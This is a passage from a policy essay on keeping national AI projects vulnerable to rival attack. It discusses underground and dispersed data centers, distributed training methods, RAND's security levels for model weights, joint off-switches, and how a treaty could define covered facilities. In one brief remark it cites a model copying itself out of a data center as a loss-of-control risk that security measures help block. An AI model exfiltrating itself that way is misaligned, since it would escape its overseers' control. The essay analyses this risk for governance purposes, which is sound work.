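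No one has built the 23-site network, but companies have built smaller versions. Google trained its Gemini model across several sites, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. Microsoft has linked data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they can work on the same training job, and has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the wider network. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it had to spread its data centers out because of the availability of land and power.

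These sites are enormous and fixed in place, so linking them gives an attacker more targets without hiding any. Spreading training across more, smaller sites requires methods that exchange results less often. The best known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for as many as 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the compute by 1.5 would, and estimates that 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result.

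Google has since trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links between data centers can supply. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent with conventional training. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training.

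Google's method also lets the remaining sites continue when one drops out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The system spent 40 percent of its time on useful work when all the chips worked as a single group, and 86 percent when they were split into 16 independent groups. The engineers were planning for broken chips, which come back after repair, whereas an attack could destroy several sites permanently. But the surviving sites could carry on in the same way, so an attacker could no longer halt a whole run by hitting one of its data centers.

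The largest training runs over the ordinary internet are much further from the frontier. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) found in *Covenant-72B* that it performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data center on almost twice as much text. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants supplied eight chips each, and compares the result to a good model from 2023 or 2024.

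Orion-100B is larger, with 100 billion weights, but its training used only 48 older chips in five American data centers. The training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of centralized training, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. The number of weights is a poor guide to a run's size, because a developer can train a very large model briefly on a few chips.

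Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, and doubted that they would catch up this decade. But Epoch AI also thinks the methods could probably work at frontier scale, and that the groups using them lack chips. A government with several gigawatts of compute would not have that problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) also estimates that frontier-scale training on many small sites is feasible, though efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. Both conclusions extrapolate from much smaller experiments, so a government that relied on them would be taking a serious technical risk.

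An intelligence recursion might be easier to disperse than training a new model. The thousands of AI systems that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine doing research could do much of their work separately, as human researchers do in different cities. Epoch AI notes that much of the compute in AI development already goes to generating practice data and solutions for models to learn from, work that is easier to split between sites than basic training.

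Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it, because a training run spread over many sites has more points of failure and needs more permits. But in the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process, so companies have a strong reason to use several smaller connections. A limit on dispersal would take away that option and might slow AI development even in a country that isn't trying to evade attack.

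### The seabed, foreign countries and orbit

China has put a data center underwater near Shanghai to save energy, water and land. It has a capacity of 24 megawatts and cost 1.6 billion yuan, about $226 million, according to the Shanghai government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025). It began operating in May 2026, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). It cost about as much per megawatt as an ordinary data center, but a state would need 21 of them to reach 500 megawatts. It is also unclear how much protection the water gives, since the site's location is public.

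Sites abroad are already much larger. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes an operating AI data center in southern Norway that supplies 42 megawatts to its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 92 megawatts by the end of 2026 for a site in the north. Six sites of that size would exceed 500 megawatts. The Norwegian sites have no special physical protection, but attacking one would mean attacking a NATO member. This might deter China more than a layer of rock would, though being in another country did not protect Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. An American project in Norway would also need the consent of the Norwegian government, which might not want to host a target.

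Several companies have proposed data centers in orbit, but none could host a frontier project in the near future. The International Space Station's solar panels generate roughly a tenth of a megawatt. A half-gigawatt data center would need thousands of times as much power, along with radiators to shed the heat. Other states can track satellites, and several have shown they can destroy them, so orbital data centers would be protected mainly by being spread across a great many satellites.

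### Protecting 500 megawatts out of 5,000

Suppose a state has 5 gigawatts of compute at exposed sites and wants 500 megawatts to keep working after an attack. These assumptions make the routes comparable:

- The rival can destroy any 40 sites above ground in one attack, but nothing underground.
- An ordinary data center takes 12 months to build and a new underground one takes three to five times as long.
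- Old mines take 24 months to convert, the time between Lefdal's announcement and its opening, and can each support 100 megawatts.
- Ordinary small sites support 50 megawatts each, and moving chips into ones that already have spare power takes six months.
- All the chips come from the exposed sites.

The 12-month figure is a rough middle value. One data building in Chongqing went from groundbreaking to trial operation in under seven months, according to Siemens' *腾龙再投百亿！西门子助力 5G 巨头刷新巴南速度！*. But it was one of eight planned for its campus, and a long wait for a grid connection could add years. The six-month figure for moving chips is a guess.

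To disperse its chips, the state needs 50 small sites, so that ten survive if the rival destroys 40. It therefore has to move 2.5 gigawatts of chips, half of its total, to be sure of keeping 500 megawatts. Burial requires moving only a tenth of the total.

Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 500 megawatts could do in one year's time what 1.5 gigawatts can do today, and in two years' time what 4.5 gigawatts can do today. The last column below applies this rate and subtracts a penalty for splitting the work, assuming that the loss Epoch AI reports for eight copies grows at a steady rate.

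| Route | Sites to prepare | Months to breakout | What the surviving 500 megawatts could do by then, in gigawatts of today's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tunnels | 1 | 36 to 60 | 13.5 to about 120 |
| Old mines | 5 | 24 | 3.3 |
| New small sites | 50 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Existing small sites | 50 | 6 | 0.6 |

Dispersal is several times faster than burial but leaves the state with less useful compute at first. A dispersal time of six months is within the range Hendrycks and Khoja give for a recursion, so the rival could face a scattered project and a rapidly improving AI at the same time. If the state dug new tunnels instead, the rival would have at least three years to respond.

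The 120-gigawatt figure assumes that algorithms will keep tripling in efficiency every year for five years, which may not happen. But even slower progress would reduce the power needed for breakout. If 5 gigawatts is enough to build some dangerous system today, then at the tripling rate the same system would need about 185 megawatts in three years and 21 megawatts in five. Lefdal could eventually supply 185 megawatts, and Tencent's tunnels may already use about 21. A state planning a tunnel that would take five years to build could therefore design it for much less than 500 megawatts, and might finish sooner.

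Such a threshold can fall quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time OpenAI needed for the original. About one-seventieth of the site could have trained the world's leading model of 2023 in the same time. Most of that change came from more and better chips, and better algorithms would reduce the necessary share further.

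How much this matters depends on what the rival fears. If it fears falling behind, a protected 21 megawatts would be little threat to its many gigawatts, because better algorithms also help its exposed data centers. If it fears that someone will build a superintelligence at all, or lose control of one, a small buried site could eventually be enough, and a ban on burying large data centers would not cover it.

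Negotiators could slow dispersal more easily than they could stop algorithms from improving. In the example, a state that has to build 50 new sites needs twice as long as one that can use existing sites with spare power and cooling. Limiting that spare capacity would therefore increase the rival's warning from six months to a year, and it would also slow rebuilding after a strike. The cloud companies that keep such capacity for new customers would object.

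## Protecting AI labs from theft while leaving them open to attack

A rival can hack an AI developer's computers or recruit an employee, then copy the model or quietly sabotage it. Developers have good reasons to keep intruders out, but better security leaves a rival fewer ways to stop a dangerous project short of bombing it. An agreement to keep data centers vulnerable would therefore have to address security against spies and hackers as well as physical defenses such as bunkers.

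### Weights and know-how

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief gets almost all the benefit of that investment without paying for it, and can use the model unmonitored.

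A thief can also steal the methods that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, which are the subject of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Weights fill a very large file, which a developer can secure on a few servers, but a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code or a casual conversation. Criminals would mostly want weights, which give them a working model immediately. An algorithm is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a superpower has all of these and could use the idea in every model it trained afterward.

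### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should usually defeat.

| Level | Attackers it should keep out | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
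| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion |

The leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred operations of the fourth size a year, but only a handful of the fifth. To reach level 5, a developer would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in use by customers, and protect them with eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that this was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The specialists it consulted largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a superpower's top-priority operation.

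### Where the labs stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts the leading labs at about level 3. That fits Anthropic's claim in May 2025 that it could withstand sophisticated attackers other than states. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes this claim in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

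The essay also describes several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about a model called Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it. In April, on the day Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model, an unauthorized group also gained access through a contractor. Using a model differs from stealing its weights, but a lab whose model outsiders can reach through a contractor is far from able to stop a superpower from stealing them. Anthropic had begun to adopt measures from level 4, such as letting its computers run only approved programs.

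No leading lab seems close to level 5. Before 2026 Anthropic was the only one that said it wanted protection against states, and *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that it was not on track. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4. Anthropic's first safety policy promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap. Outsiders have trouble checking any lab's claims. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

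Some people are working toward the top security level anyway. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 requirements meant to protect AI developers against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to arrange. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level.

### How security blocks sabotage

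On the MAIM escalation ladder, spying and cyberattacks come well before missiles. But an isolated network that keeps foreign agencies from copying a model also keeps them from sabotaging its training. Vetting removes employees who might steal the weights, and also those who might tamper with them or report on the project. At level 5, a rival would lose most of its ability to monitor the project or covertly interfere with it.

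Delaney therefore lists forgoing level 5 among the policies for people who prefer deterrence by sabotage to an American race for superintelligence. Other states could then see more of a project and hack it more effectively, so they would be less likely to use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar position for different reasons. They find it implausible that a company could secure its secrets against a superpower. They say that trying to do so could take years, would raise the risk of escalation, and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers in most American AI companies.

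For now, this policy would not require any developer to weaken its security, because nobody has reached level 5. It would also let developers go as far as level 4, which looks like a good place to stop. Level 4 should keep out criminals, terrorists and most foreign agencies, but a superpower could still get in if it made the operation a top priority, as a state that feared for its survival presumably would.

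The opening may be less useful than it looks. The largest operations RAND describes take years, while an intelligence recursion might take months, so a rival would have to break in long before it had any reason to act, and then stay hidden. If the owner discovered the intruders, it might think an attack was starting.

Superpowers may also lose their advantage over weaker attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that AI models may already rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. According to the paper, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If small states can use AI models to gain skills that only superpowers used to have, level 4 will no longer keep them out.

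RAND's security levels measure protection against theft, not disruption, so a level 5 data center might still depend on a power station that hackers could shut down. Strong security therefore hinders spying and covert tampering much more than it hinders open cyberattacks on the power supply.

### The case for strong security on both sides

A developer cannot leave its computers open to attack by China while closing them to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want weights protected from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who might release them on principle. They think publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because a release can't be undone. They have in mind roughly the attackers of level 3.

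Brundage goes further and argues that the United States and China might both gain if each had robust security, even against the other's spies. He compares this to nuclear weapons. Each country can imagine "a few edge cases" in which it would want to compromise the other's nuclear command, but would generally prefer the other's arsenal to be secure. He suspects that AI security is so difficult that the two countries must either work on it together, using designs that researchers test in the open scientific literature, or both remain insecure.

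The comparison is convincing for theft by third parties, since the United States gains nothing if terrorists steal a Chinese model. It is weaker for the edge case that MAIM addresses, a bid for superintelligence. Better locks on China's missiles do not make them more powerful, but a secure Chinese AI project might produce the strategic monopoly that Washington fears.

Strong security helps with the other fear behind MAIM, which is losing control of an AI. Defenses that stop a thief from copying weights out of a data center also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against attempting an intelligence recursion, but suggest that anyone who does attempt one consider cutting the AI's outside connections for this reason. Rivals would want to hack such a project more than any other, but they and everyone else should also want it disconnected.

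### Allowing cybersecurity but not bunkers

One compromise is to let developers secure their computers as well as they can but forbid them to harden the buildings. The models would be hard to steal, and missiles could still destroy the data centers. But a rival would have almost no other way to attack, except through the power supply.

Suppose two countries go through 100 confrontations over AI projects. In 80 of them the rival is willing to hack the project, and in 20 of those 80 it is also willing to fire missiles if hacking fails or is impossible. Hacking stops a project half the time, and missiles stop it nine times in ten.

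| | Rival can hack the project | Rival cannot hack the project |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that hacking stops | 40 | 0 |
| Missile attacks | 10 | 20 |
| Projects that missiles stop | 9 | 18 |
| Total stopped | 49 | 18 |

In this example, strong cybersecurity doubles the number of missile attacks but also lets many more projects continue. These rough figures illustrate the warning in *Against racing to AGI* about deterrence that relies on missiles alone. The result depends on how willing leaders are to fire missiles. If they would never attack a nuclear power, cybersecurity would end the danger of war over AI projects, along with most of the deterrence. The table also leaves out projects that never start because their owners fear missiles.

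A rival that could no longer spy would also know less about what it was attacking. In the same volume as Brundage's chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress and miscalculate.

Protecting computers also overlaps with protecting buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* defines the top security level as combining cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security. For the most sensitive know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated, physically hardened facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals. Staff would need security clearances and could not work remotely, and some might live on site. Of the experts they consulted, those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical measures essential against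 states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the cost.

A government that wanted a bunker could cite such recommendations and claim it was for keeping out spies. Negotiators could prevent this by judging a building by the attacks it could survive, whatever its stated purpose. Guards, locked rooms and electronic shielding would count as light defenses, and none of them requires building deep underground.

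### Inspections and off-switches

If states could no longer hack each other's projects, they would need other ways to learn about them and to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest verification as a shared form of espionage and "joint off-switches" as a shared form of sabotage.

Inspections could replace some of the lost knowledge, but level 5 is supposed to keep foreign inspectors out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative. These would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Even a perfect inspector could only report a violation, and someone else would have to stop the project.

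The most important choice in designing an off-switch is who can use it. If both governments had to agree, the one that owned the project could veto a shutdown, so the switch would be no deterrent. If either could act alone, each would be letting its main rival halt its best AI at any time, including during a war or trade dispute. That would be a major concession for a country whose economy and armed forces depended on the same data centers.

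A narrower switch might be more acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that need explicit authorization before they can join a larger network. If both governments had to approve each expansion, either could block a huge training run while smaller groups of chips kept serving customers. But this might not stop an intelligence recursion, which might not need one large network.

A shutdown by switch would hurt nobody, and nobody would mistake it for the start of a bombing campaign. But the switch would have to work even if the owner, with the chips in its own buildings, decided to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that controls built into chips will not be perfectly secure. The switch would also attract attackers, since a criminal group that seized control of it could shut down both countries' AI. It would replace many secret weaknesses with one that both governments knew about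 and could at least guard together.

Brundage suggests that suppliers could remotely deactivate exported chips if a buyer broke the rules or withdrew from verification. Since China relies on American-designed chips, this would let the United States stop some Chinese projects without giving China a comparable power. China would presumably insist on helping to design and test the off switches in American data centers. Even then, each side would probably want missiles as a backup in case its switch failed, so the data centers would have to stay exposed.

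### Stealing a model instead of stopping it

A rival that can copy a project has less reason to destroy it. Delaney points out that if China could keep stealing American models even while AI progressed very rapidly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead, and China would not need to attack. On this view, poor security helps keep the peace even if nobody uses it for sabotage.

Theft is an imperfect substitute, because the thief still needs chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might leave it behind even with the same models. If it had a fifth of the American compute, it could run 2,000 copies of an AI researcher while the United States ran 10,000. Stolen models also go out of date quickly. If automated research made a decade of progress in a year, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a model stolen a month ago would be behind by about ten months of progress at today's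 pace. The rival would need to keep stealing, and it could lose access if the lab fixed a single weakness.

Theft also does nothing to prevent a loss of control. After a theft, two countries have the same dangerous system, and the thief may understand it less well than the people who built it. A state that mainly feared losing control of AI would still want to stop the project.

Leaving algorithms lightly guarded might be safer than doing the same with weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. A terrorist group would get little from a leaked training method, but China could use it to stay close behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose models reportedly competed with leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the compute, partly because of better algorithms. But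 leaked methods would also speed up everyone who had enough chips to use them, which could bring superintelligence sooner.

The leading country may not tolerate being copied. If it moved to level 5, its rival would lose the ability to steal from its labs and to carry out most cyber sabotage at about the same time, and could probably see this coming. A target date for reaching level 5, such as 2028 or 2029, could then give the rival a deadline for using its milder options, like the zone of immunity that Ehud Barak described for Iran. An agreement could ease that pressure by requiring inspections and off-switches to be working before either country finished securing its labs.

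## Which AI facilities a limit would cover

Two governments that promised not to bury or scatter their AI data centers would have to agree on which buildings the promise covered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, suggests studying an international ban on data centers "on submarines or in bunkers". Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Barnett and Scher do not specify the size or use of the data centers that would be covered.

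A workable definition has to cover any project that could reach superintelligence but exclude hospitals, banks and ordinary cloud services. Owners also should not be able to escape it by relabeling a site. Negotiators could use a broad definition for a ban on burial, because a bank whose data center was covered by mistake would lose only the right to put it underground. Limits on dispersal would be a greater burden on owners covered by mistake, because cloud companies spread out their sites to be near customers.

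### Five possible tests

Governments could define the covered sites by electrical power, number of chips, the total computation in a training run, purpose or ownership.

| Test | What outsiders can see | Effect of more efficient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Cooling units, substations, power lines | Dangerous projects fit under the line |
| Number of chips | Little without sales records or inspectors | Dangerous projects need fewer chips |
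| Computation in a run | Almost nothing | Smaller runs become dangerous |
| Purpose | Almost nothing | More sites become capable of dangerous work |
| Ownership | Company filings, where the law requires them | More owners can afford a dangerous project |

American officials already use electricity demand to define AI data centers. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which speeds up permits, defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill to pause construction, covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that cool their hardware with liquid. It also covers sites of any size that their owners use to develop or run AI "at scale". AP reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*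 (2026) that the bill was unlikely to advance. Negotiators could still borrow its rule about racks and cooling, which would exempt many older bank and hospital systems because they use less power per rack than AI chips do.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site that seems to use 100 megawatts could easily use 75 or 135. The treaty would also have to specify whether it counted the power used by the whole facility or only by its computers, because Epoch AI assumes that the whole facility needs 20 to 40 percent more.

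The number of chips is a more direct measure of what a project can do, but nobody can count the chips in a building from outside. A fixed threshold would also go out of date. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the record has doubled every seven months since. A threshold of 70,000 would have covered hardly any sites then and would cover many more now, including some far from the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let dangerous projects stay below it.

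AI laws usually set a limit on the computation in a training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing legal thresholds all count training and ignore inference, the running of a finished model. Yet an intelligence recursion would consist largely of AI systems doing research, which is inference. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

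A computation limit is also poorly suited to a ban on bunkers, because it applies to computing jobs rather than buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid training runs of more than a trillion trillion calculations. Under the paper's assumptions, 16 H100 chips would take two years to do that many, and a site with 70,000 would take about four hours. Any large data center could therefore exceed the limit within hours, but only after its bunker had been built.

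A facility's purpose is also hard to determine. Training, internal research and serving customers can all use the same chips, and Epoch AI notes that one facility can run many jobs at once. Scher and colleagues observe that training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could keep a site from training but would not keep it from running thousands of AI systems that do research.

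Ownership is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI facility is. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Ownership is more useful for deciding which sites to count together.

Power therefore seems the best starting point for deciding which data centers a ban on burial would cover, since a rival can estimate it from outside while the owner is still building. But the power threshold would have to keep falling to cover the same level of AI capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level drops by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a 100-megawatt threshold would have to fall within a year to 33 megawatts at the slow rate and to less than 2 at the fast one.

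Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the head of a technical body could lower the limits on training immediately, but both the United States and China would have to approve the change within 30 days. That could work for training runs because they end, but a bunker remains in place, and its owner would object if a 90-megawatt hall that was legal last year became illegal this year. Negotiators could avoid some of these disputes by setting the initial limit at 20 megawatts. That would affect few existing sites, though the Lefdal mine in Norway would exceed the limit and Tencent's tunnels might be right at it. At the slow rate, it would take about a year and a half before a 20-megawatt site could do what a 100-megawatt site can do today.

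### Dividing Colossus 2 into ten

Suppose an agreement forbids burying any data center of more than 100 megawatts. If each H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, the ban would cover data centers with more than roughly 70,000 of these chips. Newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s on 946 megawatts. By contrast, Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists a site in Inner Mongolia, China, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts.

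| Chips | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| H100-class, as assumed above | 1.4 | About 70,000 |
| Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 | 0.85 | About 118,000 |
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 2.1 | About 48,000 |

Under the same electricity threshold, an American owner could bury about two and a half times as much computing power as a Chinese owner. China might ask for a threshold based on computing power instead, which would be fairer but much harder to check from space.

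The owner of a site the size of Colossus 2 could also divide it into ten sites of 94.6 megawatts, each with the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. All ten could legally go underground. To prevent this, the agreement would have to define when sites are "linked" and count linked sites together.

Epoch AI usually treats buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are less than 10 kilometers apart. A treaty with that rule would give owners a reason to build 11 kilometers apart. The Senate bill counts adjacent "or otherwise connected" sites under common control, which is broader but vague. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one group if they share a location, have connections totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Google's training run across four regions used connections slower than 25 gigabits per second, so the speed threshold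 would miss a similar project. Inspectors could apply the rule about working together only if they knew what the computers were doing.

Common ownership is not a reliable link either, because a government could order separate companies to pool their compute in an emergency. It would be simpler to cap a country's total underground AI computing, whoever owns it and however they divide it. The naval treaty of 1922 similarly limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships. Under a national cap of 100 megawatts, the ten bunkers would together have more than nine times the limit.

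Dispersal above ground needs a different calculation. In the earlier example, a state had 5 gigawatts of compute, its rival could destroy 40 sites, and 500 megawatts had to survive. An agreement could keep the surviving compute below that level by requiring each state to place more than 90 percent of its compute at its 40 largest sites. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers already hold the vast majority of AI computing power, so the rule might require little change at first.

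### Military bunkers

Barnett warns that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to let others track them. Some military computers should be underground, such as those that control nuclear weapons. Even a rival should want those computers to survive a first strike, so a complete ban on military computing in bunkers would be dangerous as well as unacceptable to generals.

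Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors, though they admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. For a limit on hardening, each government could instead list its existing bunkers and accept a cap on the power supplied to each. A few megawatts should be enough for a command post but too little for most frontier projects, at least for now. The rival could watch the power lines and cooling equipment without going inside. But governments keep some command posts secret and would not list them, so this would work only for bunkers the rival already knows about.

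Trump's executive order lets the Pentagon lease land on military bases to commercial data center projects. Soldiers and perhaps air defenses would surround a company's AI project on a base, and an attack on it would be an attack on the armed forces. If the base also held nuclear weapons or their command systems, the owner might mistake a strike on the data center for the start of a nuclear war. An agreement could keep frontier AI projects off such bases. Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent because it prohibited keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites.

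### Power plants and chip factories

If the owner of a buried data center could also bury its power and cooling equipment, a rival could no longer interrupt the center's work. The executive order covers power equipment that an owner builds or uses "principally to serve" a data center project, and an agreement could borrow that language to forbid hardening such equipment wherever it was. A rule limited to a single site would miss the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2 from across the state border in Mississippi.

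The agreement should not cover ordinary power plants. They supply homes and hospitals, and a promise to leave them open to attack would make strikes on civilians look legitimate.

Chip factories are a harder choice. An early attack on the chip supply would delay AI projects longer than an attack on data centers. But Scher and colleagues estimate that one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, and neither the United States nor China could easily promise to leave factories there undefended. Scher and colleagues propose having inspectors track chips from the factory onward and letting the two countries cap annual production. This would restrain the growth of compute without making the factories targets, but both governments would have to accept a limit on how much AI they could run.

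### Data centers in other countries

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the risks of a foreign site depend on who owns it, what work is done there, and the host country's laws and alliances. The same factors complicate deciding which sites a treaty should cover. If a US promise not to bury data centers applied only to US territory, an American company could train its models in a data center inside a mountain in the United Arab Emirates. If the promise applied only to American-owned sites, the company could rent that data center from an Emirati owner.

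The agreement would have to cover sites on a member's territory and any foreign sites that its companies owned or used. Article IX of the ABM Treaty similarly barred each side from transferring missile defenses to other countries or deploying them abroad. Scher and colleagues would also deny AI chips to nonmembers in most cases. The UAE might then have to choose between getting American chips and putting its data centers underground to protect them from Iran.

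### Storms, drones and missiles

Reinforcing a building against hurricanes or drones can also make it more resistant to missiles. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, anti-drone jamming and air defense as available protection. A treaty should define its limits by physical features such as roof thickness, because limits based on the owner's intent would repeat the argument over the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

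Negotiators could compromise on roofs, because protection from storms or small drones takes far less material than the 80 meters or more of mountain reported above Fordow. They could limit the total thickness of concrete, soil and rock above the chips to, say, two meters, and observers could check much of this during construction. But even two meters of strong concrete might stop some light missiles, so military engineers would have to test the limit against the weapons each side planned to rely on.

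Active defenses are harder to measure, since a crew can move a missile launcher in a day and a jammer meant for drones might also work against a cruise missile. Allowing them would probably do little to hinder a capable attacker. Brookings doubts that any of these measures would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or keep a site running if its outside power failed.

### Three ways to write the limit

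The figures in these sample clauses are only illustrations.

| Approach | Possible wording | Similar drafting | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on burial above a size | No party may have more than 20 megawatts of AI computing under more than two meters of cover | The ABM Treaty's limit on radar power and antenna area | Ignores scattered sites above ground |
| List of declared sites | No party may harden the data centers listed in the annex | The places named in the 1922 Pacific freeze | Ignores sites missing from the list |
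| Cap on undeclared compute | No party may have more than 50,000 H100-equivalents outside the listed sites | START I's cap on spare mobile missiles | Requires a count of every large group of chips |

The three clauses have different gaps, so a treaty could combine them. The list would be the easiest to start. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are, which they could do before negotiating any limits.

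Article V of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would submit a register of the chips, including their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and could not split up or hide groups of chips to avoid the rules. If the chips were in too many places to monitor, governments would have to consolidate them further. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned.

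Scher and colleagues mainly want to stop the development of superintelligence, and they need to know where chips are so that inspectors can monitor their use. They add that consolidated chips are easier to disable, which makes deterrence by denial more effective. This is close to agreed vulnerability, but Article V would allow a declared facility to be deep underground as long as inspectors could reach it. It would also allow one in a city, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers in remote places.

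Their line is 16 H100s, and a line at 70,000 would be more than 4,000 times higher. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 16 H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a single dense rack. They set the line this low to prevent even modest training runs, and they expect it to be difficult to enforce. They think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s, might or might not find those with 1,000, and would have serious trouble finding those with fewer than 100.

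An agreement that only kept large projects within a rival's reach could cover facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 14 megawatts. Each government could then look for undeclared sites mostly with its own satellites and spies. But if AI becomes three times as efficient every year, in about two years 1,000 H100s will be able to do the work that takes 10,000 today, and neither government could be confident of finding a site that small.

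## Checking vulnerability compared with checking AI capability

For data centers that a rival already knows about, vulnerability is much easier to check than AI capability. The rival can check a ban on burying data centers with satellite photographs of rock and concrete, but those photographs can't show the computations inside a closed building that a limit on capability would restrict. However, a few undeclared sites could defeat either kind of limit, and ruling them out takes much the same work in both cases.

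### What satellites can show

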